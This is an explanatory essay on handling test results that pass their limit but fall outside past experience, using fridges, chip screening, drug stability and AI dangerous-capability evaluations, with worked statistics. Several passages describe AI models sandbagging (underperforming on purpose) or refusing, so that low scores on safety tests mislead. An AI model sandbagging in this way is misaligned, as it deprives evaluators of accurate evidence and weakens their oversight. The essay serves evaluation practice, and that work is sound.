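# Revising evaluation pass thresholds when results fall outside past experience

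## Limits, expected ranges and pass criteria

A pass criterion is the written condition that a test result must meet for the tester to accept the thing tested. A batch of a chemical passes if it contains no more than a stated amount of some impurity. An AI model passes a safety test if it fails at some dangerous task. Most results clearly pass or fail and need no further investigation. Occasionally, a result meets the condition but is unlike any the evaluators have seen before. They then have to find out why and decide whether the condition still makes sense.

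The pass criterion is usually written in the test procedure. Under NASA's software handbook, for example, the procedure for each planned test includes the expected output and the pass/fail criteria. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its account of the European Union's AI rules that setting criteria beforehand keeps developers from adjusting their tolerance just before they decide on a release.

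### Where the number comes from

There are two ways to set the number in a pass criterion. The first is to ask what people can tolerate, such as how much impurity a worker can safely handle or how much help an attacker could get from a machine before the danger becomes too great. This bound is called a requirement limit, and it applies regardless of past results.

The other way is to use past results as a baseline and calculate an expected range from them, the span in which the next result should fall if nothing has changed. Quality engineers call the ends of that range "control limits" and call requirement limits "specification limits". JMP's *Control Limits in Control Chart Builder* (2026), a help page for a statistics program, distinguishes control limits, which come from the data, from the specification, which the customer or the design defines.

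In a worked example from SPC for Excel's *Control Limits and Specifications* (2022), 25 measurements of a product average 50.01, and the expected range calculated from them is 39.71 to 60.30. The customer's specification is 35 to 65. A reading of 62 would therefore meet the specification but be unusual for the process. Neither range can be calculated from the other, and narrowing the specification would not change how much the process varies.

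A process is stationary if the distribution of its results stays the same over time, so that old results can be used to predict the range of new ones. AI test scores are non-stationary when each new model outscores the last, because their distribution shifts.

In *The New Definition of Trouble*, the statistician Donald Wheeler described a supplier that watched its requirement limit and ignored its expected range. The supplier made a product in five steps across three plants, and the first 29 batches all worked for the customer. Batch 30 and many later batches failed in the customer's plant. Every batch had met its specification at every handover, so investigators had no obvious place to look. They started with the last step and worked backwards for eight months.

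The cause was an impurity found at the first step, which Wheeler calls Compound M. Its limit was 1,500 parts per million (ppm). In the first 29 batches, its level ranged from 0 to 167 ppm. It then climbed as high as 346 ppm, and later to 969 ppm, still less than two thirds of the limit. After the trouble began, only batches with less than 200 ppm worked.

The supplier had taken the 1,500 ppm limit from the rules for handling the liquid safely. It was a good limit for that purpose, but it had no bearing on whether the product would work in a customer's plant. Nobody had written a limit for that, because nobody knew that Compound M mattered. Only a comparison with past levels could have given a warning, and a simple chart of them would have shown the change at batch 30.

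### Four kinds of result

A result can meet or break its limit and can fall inside or outside past experience, which gives four possibilities. For example, a household might want its food kept below 5°C and own a fridge that has always read between 2.5 and 3.5°C.

| | Inside past experience | Outside past experience |
|---|---|---|
| Limit met | The fridge reads 3°C, as on most days. | The fridge reads 4.7°C. The food is safe, but the fridge has never been this warm. |
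| Limit broken | A neighbour's old fridge, which always runs at 6 to 7°C, reads 6.5°C. Nobody is surprised, and the milk goes off early. | The fridge reads 12°C on the morning after a power cut. |

The discussion that follows is mainly about the top-right cell, where a result meets the limit but falls outside past experience. The written criterion gives no reason to stop in this case. The aerospace term "out-of-family" covers such results, and *White Paper on Definitions for and Approach to Anomaly Handling* (Leveson and Katz, 2004) applies it even to results within every specification. The bottom row usually needs less discussion, because a broken limit is a reason to act whether or not anyone is surprised.

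Wheeler drew much the same table in a column for Quality Digest, although he was sorting whole processes rather than single results. He used "the brink of chaos" for the state in which the product conforms but the process is unpredictable. He argued that people neglect the process while everything passes, so whatever is disturbing it stays in place until failures begin without warning. That isn't always true, since the fridge may be warm only because somebody left the door open, and it may read 3°C again tomorrow. But the household can't tell an open door from a failing compressor using the 5°C limit alone, so an unusual reading, even one that passes, is a good reason to check.

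### AI tests, where a low score is a pass

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. Many evaluations use benchmarks. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum's overview of practice among AI developers, describes these as standardised tests that allow comparison across models and over time. The score is usually the share of items that the model gets right. This score is an estimate with some uncertainty, and NIST, the US standards institute, has used results from 22 language models on three common benchmarks to demonstrate a better way to calculate that uncertainty.

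A score means little without a comparison. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of governments, gives the example of a score of 10%, which could be strong or poor depending on how people do on the same questions. Evaluators often call such a human score a baseline, a term they also use for past results. Experts' scores help to show how good 10% is, while earlier models' scores show how surprising it is.

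For dangerous abilities, the requirement limit is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer's own policy calls for stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published safety policies, nine of which included such thresholds. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Developers derive these thresholds from threat models, which are accounts of how a model could lead to a catastrophe, and in principle don't use past scores to set them.

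Evaluators can't test that threshold directly by letting a model help somebody build a weapon, so they use substitute tests. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Holden Karnofsky (2024) calls the hardest of these limit evals. In one, the model would have to guide an amateur through an entire harmless task as difficult as producing such a weapon. This would be slow and expensive, so developers mostly begin with something cheaper, such as a set of questions about laboratory biology. A model that can't answer the questions presumably couldn't get an amateur through the laboratory work either. A low score therefore counts as a pass, since it helps show that the model lacks the capability and has not reached the threshold.

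If a model scores high on a test of virus knowledge, the developer can no longer use that test to argue that the model is safe, and needs a harder test or stronger safeguards. The score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, because answering questions about viruses is very different from growing one.

The reasoning also fails if the score is low for some other reason. The model may have refused to answer, or it may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The Frontier Model Forum lists both, and describes developers who keep versions of their models with fewer safety restrictions for testing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also warns about poor elicitation, which means failing to draw out what a model can do, for example by using a badly chosen prompt. So a score can be suspicious because it is too low. A large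 new model that does much worse on a biology test than its smaller predecessor passes by a wider margin, but it still belongs at the top right of the table.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) calls for both a limit and an expectation. The code is a voluntary way for makers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, and must include at least one tier that the model has not reached. They also apply a safety margin to allow for weak elicitation and for improvements after the test. Separately, the code's Safety & Security Chapter calls for developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. A model could come much closer to the next tier than the estimate implied and still not reach it.

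Some developers build their expectations into the criteria. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they may decide in advance how large an improvement will trigger closer testing, no matter how far the model seems to be from any threshold.

### Too many faults, or too much ability

The level of Compound M was a measure of faults. Everyone would agree that less of it is better, and a level above any in the baseline meant something had gone wrong that an engineer could in principle find and fix.

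A model can also exceed an assumed bound by being more capable than its evaluators thought possible. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) reports on Astra, a model the company had not yet released. OpenAI's policy has two capability thresholds for cyberattacks, High and Critical. A model is Critical if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI had placed earlier models at High. After testing Astra for a few days, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical.

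This was a weaker statement than saying that Astra had crossed the line, because it meant only that OpenAI no longer had grounds for saying the model was below it. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described preliminary evidence that Astra may meet the threshold. Strictly speaking, Astra therefore sat between the top and bottom rows of the table, since it was unclear whether the model was within the limit.

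The two kinds of surprise call for different questions. With Compound M, the engineers wanted to know what had broken. Astra's results were not a defect to remove, since OpenAI wants more capable models, and the same results that undermined the safety case would have been good news for anyone who wanted a better programming tool. An evaluator in a case like Astra's needs to ask what else the model can now do, including things nobody thought to test because earlier models were nowhere near able to do them.

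### Three kinds of revision

People speak loosely of "updating the threshold" after a surprise, and they may mean any of three things.

They may mean recalculating the expected range by adding new results to the baseline. This changes which results will count as surprising next time, but not what anyone can tolerate. If the supplier had simply added batches 30 to 51 to its records, the span of past results would have stretched from 167 to 346 ppm. A batch at 300 ppm would then have looked ordinary but still have failed in the customer's plant.

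Changing a requirement limit is a decision about harm, so how often a result has occurred is not a sufficient reason to change it. Wheeler's column in Quality Digest treats a change of specification as a last resort that needs the customer's approval. Leveson and Katz would allow it only after engineers have found the root cause and worked out how bad the worst case could be. Both sources have in mind a supplier or an engineer who wants a looser limit, but evidence can also support a tighter one. For Compound M, it supported adding a much tighter limit of about 200 ppm for the customer's sake. The old limit of 1,500 ppm could stay in force beside it, since the liquid was no more dangerous to handle than before.

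The third possibility is to replace the test. Developers do this when models score so well on a benchmark that it no longer separates stronger models from weaker ones. The threshold can stay the same. Anthropic, for example, describes its capability thresholds in words and admits that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed one, so it can change tests without changing the thresholds. But a new test has no baseline, so evaluators can't say which scores would be surprising until several models have taken it.

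A replacement test also needs a new pass mark, because keeping the old one can change the limit without anyone deciding to. For example, a developer might treat any score below 50% on a test of dangerous biology as a pass, then switch to a harder test and keep the 50% mark. A model needs more ability to reach 50% on the harder test, so the developer will pass models that would have failed the old one.

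## Results that meet the limit but do not fit past experience

In December 2004 Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, and Rich Katz, of NASA's Office of Logic Design, argued that meeting the limit does not settle whether a result is acceptable. They objected that some organisations called any odd behaviour "in-family" once somebody had accepted it, a habit they linked to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. They proposed stricter definitions of "in-family" and "out-of-family".

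### What it takes to be in-family

According to Leveson and Katz, in-family behaviour must first meet the requirements and stay within the specification limits, so familiar behaviour can still be out-of-family. An example is the neighbour's old fridge, which always runs at 6 to 7°C.

The behaviour must also fall within the range that engineers expect from earlier samples of the same or similar equipment, even if the specification allows far more. Even within that range, a value can be out-of-family if performance is trending away from earlier samples. For example, if a household's fridge reads 2.6, 2.9, 3.2 and 3.4°C on four successive days, each reading is within its usual range of 2.5 to 3.5°C, but the next day's reading will probably be above it.

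Finally, events belong to the same family only if the same mechanism produced them. Two readings of 3.4°C belong to different families if one was caused by a hot day and the other by a worn door seal. This is the hardest condition to apply, because the cause can't be determined from the number alone. Applied strictly, it would require a laboratory to find the cause of each reading before calling it in-family, and no laboratory investigates every ordinary reading. The condition is most useful when somebody wants to excuse a new oddity by pointing to an old one, since they would have to show that both had the same cause.

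The white paper gives the example of programmable chips in an accelerated life test, which ages parts faster than normal use would. At 125°C, engineers measured each chip's leakage current, the small current that flows when ideally none would. The specification allowed a total of 25 milliamps (mA). In chip number 50718, one of the two contributors to the total was under 2.5 mA and the other was under 4 mA, so the chip leaked at most about a quarter of the limit. But all the samples came from a single wafer, the disc of silicon that a manufacturer cuts into chips, and number 50718 stood apart from the others, whose readings lay close together. The engineers were still analysing it when Leveson and Katz wrote, but had already found a fault.

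One of NASA's recommended practices at the time called for a problem report whenever equipment departed from a requirement in a way that affected its function. The chip met every requirement, so the practice didn't require anyone to report it. This is only one chip, which Leveson and Katz picked because it made their point. It shows that a fault can lie behind an unusual passing result, but it doesn't establish that this is usually the case.

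### Why a surprise weakens a pass

Leveson and Katz write only that an unusual value may point to an unidentified failure mode. Spelled out, the argument behind this runs roughly as follows:

1. Past results came from a mechanism that engineers know well enough to predict the next result.
2. A result outside the predicted range suggests that a different mechanism is at work.
3. Whoever set the limit did not have that mechanism in mind.
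4. So meeting the limit gives less assurance than it did before.

Past results can mix several mechanisms without anyone noticing, so the claim that they reflect a known mechanism is often too generous. Some machines test up to 16 chips at once. *Improving Electronic Sensor Reliability by Robust Outlier Screening* (Moreno-Lizaranzu and Cuesta, 2013) describes badly calibrated test heads whose readings were shifted relative to one another. A chart of all the readings had two humps, and a range calculated from both would have been too wide to catch many outliers.

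A family of parts can also share a fault. In *Some not-so-intuitive lessons from key on-orbit failures and anomalies since 2005*, the NASA engineer Jesse Leitner describes a manufacturing flaw in ceramic capacitors that seriously harmed six spacecraft. After an instrument on one of them, Landsat 8, began to draw a growing current in orbit, engineers scanned spare capacitors from the same production lot and found internal splits in about half. A split capacitor would hardly have looked unusual compared with the rest of its lot. Because faults can be shared in this way, a pass that fits past results gives less assurance, but that is no reason to be more confident in a surprising pass.

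The inference that an odd result comes from a different mechanism is easier to dispute. A sceptic would say that most odd readings come from chance or measurement error. If results follow a bell curve and the process does not change, about one reading in 370 will still fall more than three standard deviations (a measure of spread) from the average. A laboratory that takes a thousand readings a day should expect two or three of them to fall that far out.

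There is good evidence that an unusual result within the limit need not signal a problem. Moreno-Lizaranzu and Cuesta studied 205,671 chips that had passed every test at the chipmaker Freescale, 26 of which later failed in customers' hands. They found that if Freescale had used all of the roughly 1,500 tests on each chip to reject those with unusual readings, it would have had to discard 40% of the good chips to catch nine of the 26. Discarding about 35% of the chips at random would have caught as many, so an unusual reading somewhere among the tests did not help identify the chips that would fail.

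Using only tests that had correlated with past failures reduced the loss to 16.9%, and also judging the readings from each test head separately reduced it to 8.9%. On those figures, about one in 2,000 of the discarded chips would have failed in use, compared with one in 7,900 of all the chips that passed. Chips with unusual readings were therefore about four times as likely to fail, but failure was still very unlikely. These figures may overstate how well the method works if the failures used to choose the tests included the same 26.

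Most results that meet the limit but do not fit past experience are harmless, but no one can tell from the number alone whether a particular result is. Such a result is therefore a reason to investigate, provided that the test is relevant and the comparison with past results is fair. *Identification of Out-of-Trend Stability Results, Part II* (Pharmaceutical Technology, 2005), an article by expert teams from drug companies, treats an alert as a signal to begin an investigation and not as proof of anything.

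People are quick to assume that a reading is harmless. Graham's *Out of Specification Guidance* (2018) draws on 13 years of inspecting contract laboratories for Britain's medicines regulator. Inspectors most often faulted laboratories for dismissing a bad result on a theory that had no real evidence behind it. Those results had broken their specification, which gives a laboratory every reason to be careful. Laboratories probably feel even less pressure to find evidence when a result has passed.

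Repeating a measurement doesn't always reveal a fault. In 2007, during ground tests of NASA's Solar Dynamics Observatory, engineers traced a malfunction to a leaky capacitor, but it worked properly when they retested it. They found a split running from one end to the other only after cutting into it. They replaced the capacitor and left the rest of the lot in place. In 2014 a capacitor on the same board failed in orbit, and engineers classified the failure as random. According to Leitner, a later review suggested that the trouble was related to a flaw that had harmed another spacecraft. The case shows how a real fault can look like noise, although it did not begin with an unexpected pass, since the 2007 capacitor had plainly malfunctioned.

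If the measurement was wrong, the pass is unreliable too, because it came from the same instrument. For example, a household that blames a strange reading on a faulty thermometer can't rely on that thermometer to show that the food is below 5°C.

When a limit applies to the direct cause of harm, it doesn't matter which faults people had in mind when they set it. The 5°C limit still works whatever warmed the fridge, because warmth itself spoils food. But engineers care about leakage current partly as a sign of the chip's condition, and a limit on a sign is only as good as the list of faults considered when it was set. The capacitors on the six spacecraft met their military specification, but its tests couldn't detect the flaw. The pass mark on a set of biology questions for an AI model is also a limit on a sign, so sandbagging can make a low score misleading.

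On this argument, an odd pass gives less assurance, but it is not a failure. The weather satellite GOES-17, launched in March 2018, had heat pipes to cool its main imager. In ground tests they performed differently from other heat pipes of the same kind. The project made a serious effort to find out why, then accepted them because they met the specification. Soon after starting them up in orbit, engineers found that they were underperforming and spent months trying to improve them. Leitner doesn't show that the odd test results and the trouble in orbit had the same cause, though it is hard not to suspect that they did. He objects that nobody recorded a risk, which would have kept people's attention on the pipes, but he doesn't object to the project accepting them.

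### Car electronics: discard the odd part

The electronics industry applies this reasoning in a routine called part average testing. Carmakers want fewer than ten defects per million in an electrical module. Since a module contains hundreds of components, Moreno-Lizaranzu and Cuesta put the tolerable rate for each component below one per million. The Automotive Electronics Council, an industry body, published the guideline AEC-Q001 for removing abnormal parts. Semiconductor Engineering's *Part Average Tests For Auto ICs Not Good Enough* gives the basic rule that a part fails if it is within its datasheet limits but outside its distribution.

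The simplest version uses fixed limits that engineers calculate from many batches. yieldWerx's *Ultimate Guide to Outlier Detection Using Part Average Testing* reproduces the council's formula:

static limits = robust mean ± 6 × robust standard deviation

"Robust" means that a few extreme values can't distort the calculation much. A more sensitive version, dynamic part average testing, recalculates the limits for each wafer or batch:

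limits = mean ± *k* × standard deviation

Here *k* is normally 6. The council also has a version for lopsided distributions. Its upper limit is the median plus *k* × 0.43 × (99th percentile − median), and its lower limit uses the 1st percentile in the same way. In a bell curve, multiplying the distance from the median to the 99th percentile by 0.43 gives one standard deviation, because that distance is 2.33 standard deviations.

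Limits as wide as six standard deviations make sense because a chip can go through 1,500 tests. If the results of each test followed a bell curve and the limits were at three standard deviations, an average healthy chip would fall outside the limits on about four tests. With limits at six, about three healthy chips in a million would fall outside the limits on any test.

DigiKey's training presentation *Automotive Grade Transistors and Discretes* (2012) gives an example of a part with a guaranteed datasheet minimum of 40 volts and an expected range, based on past results, of 46 to 54 volts. A part that measures 43 volts passes standard testing but fails the automotive criteria.

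The maker doesn't need to investigate each rejected chip, because chips are cheap and there are plenty more on the wafer. That isn't true of a satellite or an AI model. Makers also don't use part average testing for every customer. At Freescale, 48% of wafers went through some form of it, and devices for non-critical uses didn't need it. NASA is interested in the practice as a buyer. According to Leitner's *Phasing in COTS EEE parts in NASA*, the agency's working definition of a parts maker it can trust without extra screening includes having rules for removing outlier parts and abnormal batches.

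### Drugs: investigate the odd result

Drug companies store samples from a batch and test them at intervals until the expiry date, to check that the drug stays within its specification. A result outside the specification is called "out of specification". A result that meets it but is unexpected, given normal measurement error and normal change over time, is called "out of trend". The companies' expert teams developed advice on out-of-trend results after a 2003 workshop with the US Food and Drug Administration. They offered it as a set of options, but US regulations require written procedures for investigating any unexplained discrepancy.

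Most drugs change slowly in storage, so a single fixed range won't always do. A value that is normal after two years could be alarming after three months. One solution is to apply the range to the change instead of the value:

out-of-trend limits = average change in past batches ± *K* × standard deviation of those changes

*K* can be 3 if the changes follow a bell curve. In an example from Pharmaceutical Technology, a measurement falls from 100.7 at the start to 98.4 at month 6 and 95.3 at month 12. At month 12, the change from the previous test is −3.1, or about −0.52 a month, and the change since the start is −5.4. The company would compare one of these figures with the same figure for earlier batches. *What is the difference between OOS / OOE / OOT?*, a guide to the terms, defines an out-of-trend result more generally as one that falls outside a prediction interval or fails a statistical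 process control criterion.

The article distinguishes three levels of alert, and higher levels should prompt deeper investigation. A single odd result is an analytical alert, and the laboratory is the first possible cause to investigate. Several odd results in a row, or across several batches, are a process control alert, which may point to a change in the laboratory or the factory. A compliance alert means that the drug looks likely to break its specification before the expiry date. To detect one, statisticians can fit a line through the batch's results so far and extend it to that date. This is a practical form of Leveson and Katz's condition about trends, but it tests whether the line will cross the limit, not just whether it is leaving the family.

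Pharmaceutical Technology accepts that the method produces false alarms. Tighter limits catch more real problems but also lead to more investigations of results that turn out to be fine. The expert teams suggest choosing the balance case by case, with fewer alarms where each investigation would be very complex, and they consider it natural for several investigations to find no clear cause.

### Results that are too good

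In DigiKey's example, a part that measures 56 volts also fails, even though the datasheet guarantees a minimum of only 40. The definition of out-of-family and the formula both apply to unusually good results as well as bad ones. If something made this part differ from all the others, it may have changed other properties too, including some that nobody measures. The drug companies' article also recommends both upper and lower limits for analytical alerts, because these alerts exist to catch laboratory errors, which can make a drug look better as easily as worse.

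Rejecting every unexpectedly good result would be a mistake. If a company switches to a better supplier of raw material and its drug then keeps longer, the switch explains the result, and the company can calculate a new range from batches made after it. A good result is suspicious when nobody can explain it. Even then, discarding what was tested makes sense only if it is cheap to replace. Otherwise it is better to keep it and find out what else is different.

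### Results with no family

A first-ever test has no earlier results to compare with, so the pass rests on the limit alone. The tester therefore shouldn't write "nothing unusual" in the report. Participants at the 2003 workshop concluded that drug companies should look for out-of-trend results mainly in routine annual batches, and not in the first batches made for a new drug's application, because out-of-trend limits usually need past data.

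When a product has too few past results of its own, similar items can provide a baseline. Chips on the first wafer of a new product can be compared with one another, because a manufacturer makes and tests so many together. A drug company can pool results from different strengths or package sizes if it shows that they degrade at the same rate. If they don't, the pooled limits may be wrong for each of them.

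Relying on a similar product's record is riskier. In his slides on commercial parts, Leitner allows it as a basis for judging reliability but warns that applying the record to a different product may be complex. GOES-17 is an example of what can go wrong. The project chose propylene heat pipes, a newer technology that had flown on two Japanese missions, without fully knowing how those earlier versions differed. Two flights also provide very little experience to compare against. NASA's working definition of an "established" commercial part requires at least a year of stable production and more than a million sold. No AI developer has nearly that many earlier models to compare a new one with.

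### Which family a result belongs to

Even with plenty of data, whether a result looks unusual can depend on what it is compared with. *Adaptive Outlier Detection for Power MOSFETs Based on Gaussian Process Regression* (2022) examined chips that switch electrical power, whose properties vary gradually across a wafer. Many chips that differed from their neighbours fell within limits calculated from the whole wafer. A model that predicted each chip's value from its position identified them, although most of their values were still within the datasheet's range. Leveson and Katz's faulty chip was easy to spot partly because all the samples came from one wafer. It might have looked normal in a mixed group with a wider spread.

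New generations make the choice harder. The drug companies' article advises leaving out batches made before a process improvement, because the baseline must represent future batches as well as past ones, but it also warns against cutting the history too short. In chipmaking, the newest designs have disrupted the method itself. Semiconductor Engineering's *Advanced Part Average Testing For Chips* explains that results used to form a bell curve, which made outliers fairly simple to find, but no longer do so for leading-edge designs and packages that combine several chips.

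With every new model, an AI developer has to decide whether it belongs to the same family as earlier models. Suppose a model trained by a new method scores far above its predecessors on a test of hacking skills, but below the capability threshold. If the evaluators count it as a member of the old family, the score is out-of-family and they have to explain it. If they treat it as the first of a new family, they have no baseline for calling any score unusual. A developer in a hurry could therefore avoid explaining any unexpected score by declaring the model a new generation.

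The obvious safeguard is to decide which family a model belongs to before testing it, based on how the developer built it and not on how it scored. Drug companies can do the same using their records of manufacturing changes. But even an honest decision that the model belongs to a new family doesn't make its pass any more convincing, because the test is then the first for that family, and the limit was set before any such model existed.

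## Calculating how unusual a result is

Before investigating unusual results, evaluators have to decide how far a new result must fall from past ones to count as unusual. The standard calculations assume that the process producing the results is stationary. Results from successive AI models don't fit that assumption, but results from repeated tests of a single unchanged model come close.

Suppose a developer gives the same model a test of hacking skills once a week, drawing new questions of equal difficulty each time. A score below 75 is a pass. The first eight scores are 61, 62, 60, 57, 58, 60, 63 and 59, with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 2. In the ninth week the model scores 66, which is well below the threshold but higher than any earlier score.

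### The chance of a record

If the order of the scores carries no information, each of the nine is equally likely to be the highest. Ignoring ties, the latest score has a 1/9 chance of beating the other eight. With *n* past results, the chance of a record high is 1/(*n* + 1). A record low is equally likely, so even if nothing has changed, the latest score has a 2/9 chance of falling outside the range of the first eight.

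This calculation works whether or not the scores follow a bell curve, but it needs a lot of data. The range of past results has at least a 95% chance of containing the next one only if there are at least 39 past results. The calculation also ignores how far a result falls outside that range, so 64 and 94 would both count simply as records. For the supplier in Wheeler's example, the batch after the 29 good ones had a one-in-30 chance of setting a record for Compound M even if nothing had gone wrong. Its level was twice as high as any before it, which was much stronger evidence of a problem than the record alone.

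### Control limits

Walter Shewhart, an American engineer, invented the control chart in the 1920s to separate real changes in a process from ordinary variation. For single measurements, the limits are:

control limits = average ± 2.660 × average moving range

NIST's *Individuals Control Charts* defines a moving range as the absolute difference between two successive measurements. In the example, the moving ranges are 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and their average is 2.29. The control limits are therefore 53.9 and 66.1, and the new score of 66 is just inside them.

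Advantive's *Formulas and Tables* lists the factor 2.660 for this kind of chart. Two random draws from a bell curve differ by 1.128 standard deviations on average, so dividing the average moving range by 1.128 estimates the standard deviation. Each limit is three of these standard deviations from the average, and 3 divided by 1.128 is about 2.660.

The limits are calculated from moving ranges because a change in the process during the baseline period would inflate the standard deviation of all the scores. Limits set at three times that standard deviation would then be wider, making the change harder to detect. For example, if the eight scores had been 57, 58, 57, 58, 62, 63, 62 and 63, the standard deviation method would give limits of 51.8 and 68.2. The moving range method would give 56.2 and 63.8, because the jump in the middle affects only one of the seven moving ranges.

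Control limits don't come with an exact probability. Wheeler writes in *When Do I Recalculate My Limits?* that Shewhart chose three standard deviations because in practice it struck a good balance between reacting to noise and missing real changes. Wheeler considers limits temporary until they are based on 15 to 20 values, so by his standard the limits from eight scores are temporary. He sees little point in revising limits based on more than 50 values.

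### Prediction intervals and tolerance intervals

A prediction interval is a range that will contain the next result with a stated probability. If the results follow a bell curve, the formula is:

prediction interval = average ± *t* × standard deviation × √(1 + 1/*n*)

If the evaluators knew the true average and standard deviation, they could expect 95% of scores to fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the average. With only eight scores, they have to estimate both. The square root allows for error in the average, and the multiplier *t*, from a standard statistical table, allows for error in the standard deviation. For eight scores and a 95% interval, *t* is 2.365 and the square root is 1.061, so the interval extends 2.51 standard deviations either side of the average. That gives a range of 55.0 to 65.0, and 66 is outside it. An evaluator who used 1.96 instead of 2.51 would raise a false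 alarm about 11% of the time, rather than 5%.

The 95% applies to the whole procedure of collecting eight scores, calculating the range and taking one more score. It doesn't mean this particular range will contain 95% of all future scores. If the first eight scores happened to be unusually close together, the range will be too narrow every week until somebody recalculates it.

Someone who wants to keep using one range for a long time needs a tolerance interval, which contains at least a stated share of all results with a stated confidence:

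tolerance interval = average ± *K* × standard deviation

The *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 1* gives a *K* of 3.732 for a range that covers 95% of results with 95% confidence, based on eight values. This makes the range in the example 52.5 to 67.5. With three values *K* is 9.916, and with two it is 37.674, so two past scores support almost no conclusion about where most scores will fall.

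| Calculation | Range from the eight scores | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest to highest | 57 to 63 | The next score will fall inside about seven times in nine. |
| 1.96 standard deviations | 56.1 to 63.9 | It would contain 95% of scores if the true average were exactly 60 and the true standard deviation exactly 2. |
| 95% prediction interval | 55.0 to 65.0 | The next score will fall inside 95% of the time. |
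| Control limits | 53.9 to 66.1 | A score outside is worth investigating. There is no exact probability. |
| Tolerance interval | 52.5 to 67.5 | With 95% confidence, it contains at least 95% of all scores. |

The score of 66 is three standard deviations above the average. If the true average and standard deviation were known, the chance of a score that far from the average would be one in 370. Because both are estimated from only eight scores, the chance is about one in 40. That is unusual enough to justify running the test again, but not enough to conclude that the model has changed.

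### How much AI scores vary between runs

Real AI scores vary about as much as those in the example. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts by AI agents, built on three models, to fix problems in real software. Most researchers run each task once and report the share solved. For an unchanged model, that share differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness from the model's choice of words. A reported gain of two or three points may therefore be noise.

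Developers rarely have even eight repeat runs. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, includes five runs of one model, with an average of 67.28 and a standard deviation of 0.94. By the formula above, the 95% prediction interval for a sixth run is 64.4 to 70.1. Much of the variation came from 16 borderline tasks, out of 32, on which the model passed the formal checks in some runs and failed them in others. It passed every time on 15 of the remaining tasks and failed every time on one.

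The calculation is barely useful with only three runs. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making programs more efficient, the leading agent, Hy4-Preview, scored 34.61, 32.74 and 40.18. The prediction interval for a fourth run is 16.6 to 55.1, which includes the average score of every other agent in the comparison except the worst.

One remedy is to use other agents' runs to help estimate the spread. The same table covers eight agents with three runs each, and combining their standard deviations narrows the interval for Hy4-Preview to between 29.8 and 41.8. But this assumes that all eight agents' scores vary equally from run to run. Their standard deviations ranged from 0.6 to 3.9 points, and three runs each are too few to tell whether that range reflects real differences or chance.

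### When nothing has failed

Many safety tests produce a count of failures, and often the count is zero. If a model fails at a true rate *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that the clean record leaves reasonably possible. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact answer, which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large:

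upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, a failure rate of up to about 1% is still possible after 300 trials with no failures, because a model that fails once in 100 trials has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 without a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the rule for samples larger than 30. For eight trials the exact formula is better, and it gives a possible rate of up to 31%. If the model in the example had also been free to break into other computers during its eight weekly tests and had never done so, that would be very weak evidence that it never will.

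The guide adds that researchers must ask how thoroughly anyone looked for harm. The formula counts a failure that nobody noticed as a success.

The upper limit is also not an estimate of the rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule can make a drug's unobserved side effects seem more common than they are. A harmless drug tested on 50 people has an upper limit of about 6% for any side effect because the trial was small.

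Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, show how this limits comparisons between models. They trained a small model to write a safer line of code for comparing passwords. Neither the original nor the retrained model typically failed in 2,000 attempts. By the rule of three, each could still fail up to 0.15% of the time, so the test couldn't show whether the training had helped. It took a few hundred thousand attempts to show that it had.

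To rule out a failure rate of one in a million with 95% confidence, a developer would need about three million trials without a failure. People send popular models far more than a million requests a day, so even that rate would mean regular failures.

### Checking hundreds of measurements at once

An evaluator who checks 200 measurements of a new model, each against its own 95% prediction interval, should expect about ten to fall outside even if nothing has changed. If the measurements are independent, the chance of at least one falling outside is 1 − 0.95²⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% for each measurement still leaves an 87% chance of at least one. The standards body ASTM describes the same problem in its guide to monitoring groundwater around waste sites, where engineers make hundreds of comparisons at a time, sometimes a thousand or more. ASTM considers at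 least one failed comparison virtually guaranteed.

The simplest correction, named after Carlo Bonferroni, is to divide the acceptable chance of any false alarm by the number of measurements. For example, keeping that chance below 5% across 200 measurements means allowing each measurement a false alarm rate of 0.025%. This works even if the measurements are related to one another.

The correction makes the ranges much wider, especially when there are few past results. For the eight scores in the example, the prediction interval would grow from 2.5 to 7.2 standard deviations either side of the mean, and would then run from 45.6 to 74.4. The pass mark is 75, so almost any score that passed would also count as ordinary. With a very long baseline, the corrected range would extend only 3.7 standard deviations either side, so more past results would narrow it a great deal.

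Repeating the test is another way to reduce false alarms. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Unified Guidance* (2009) combines prediction limits with retesting. If evaluators investigate only when the results of two independent tests both fall outside a range with a 5% false-alarm rate, the rate drops to 0.25%, or an average of half a false alarm per 200 measurements. The reduction is smaller when both tests use a range based on the same few past scores. If those scores happened to be low, both results will tend to look too high.

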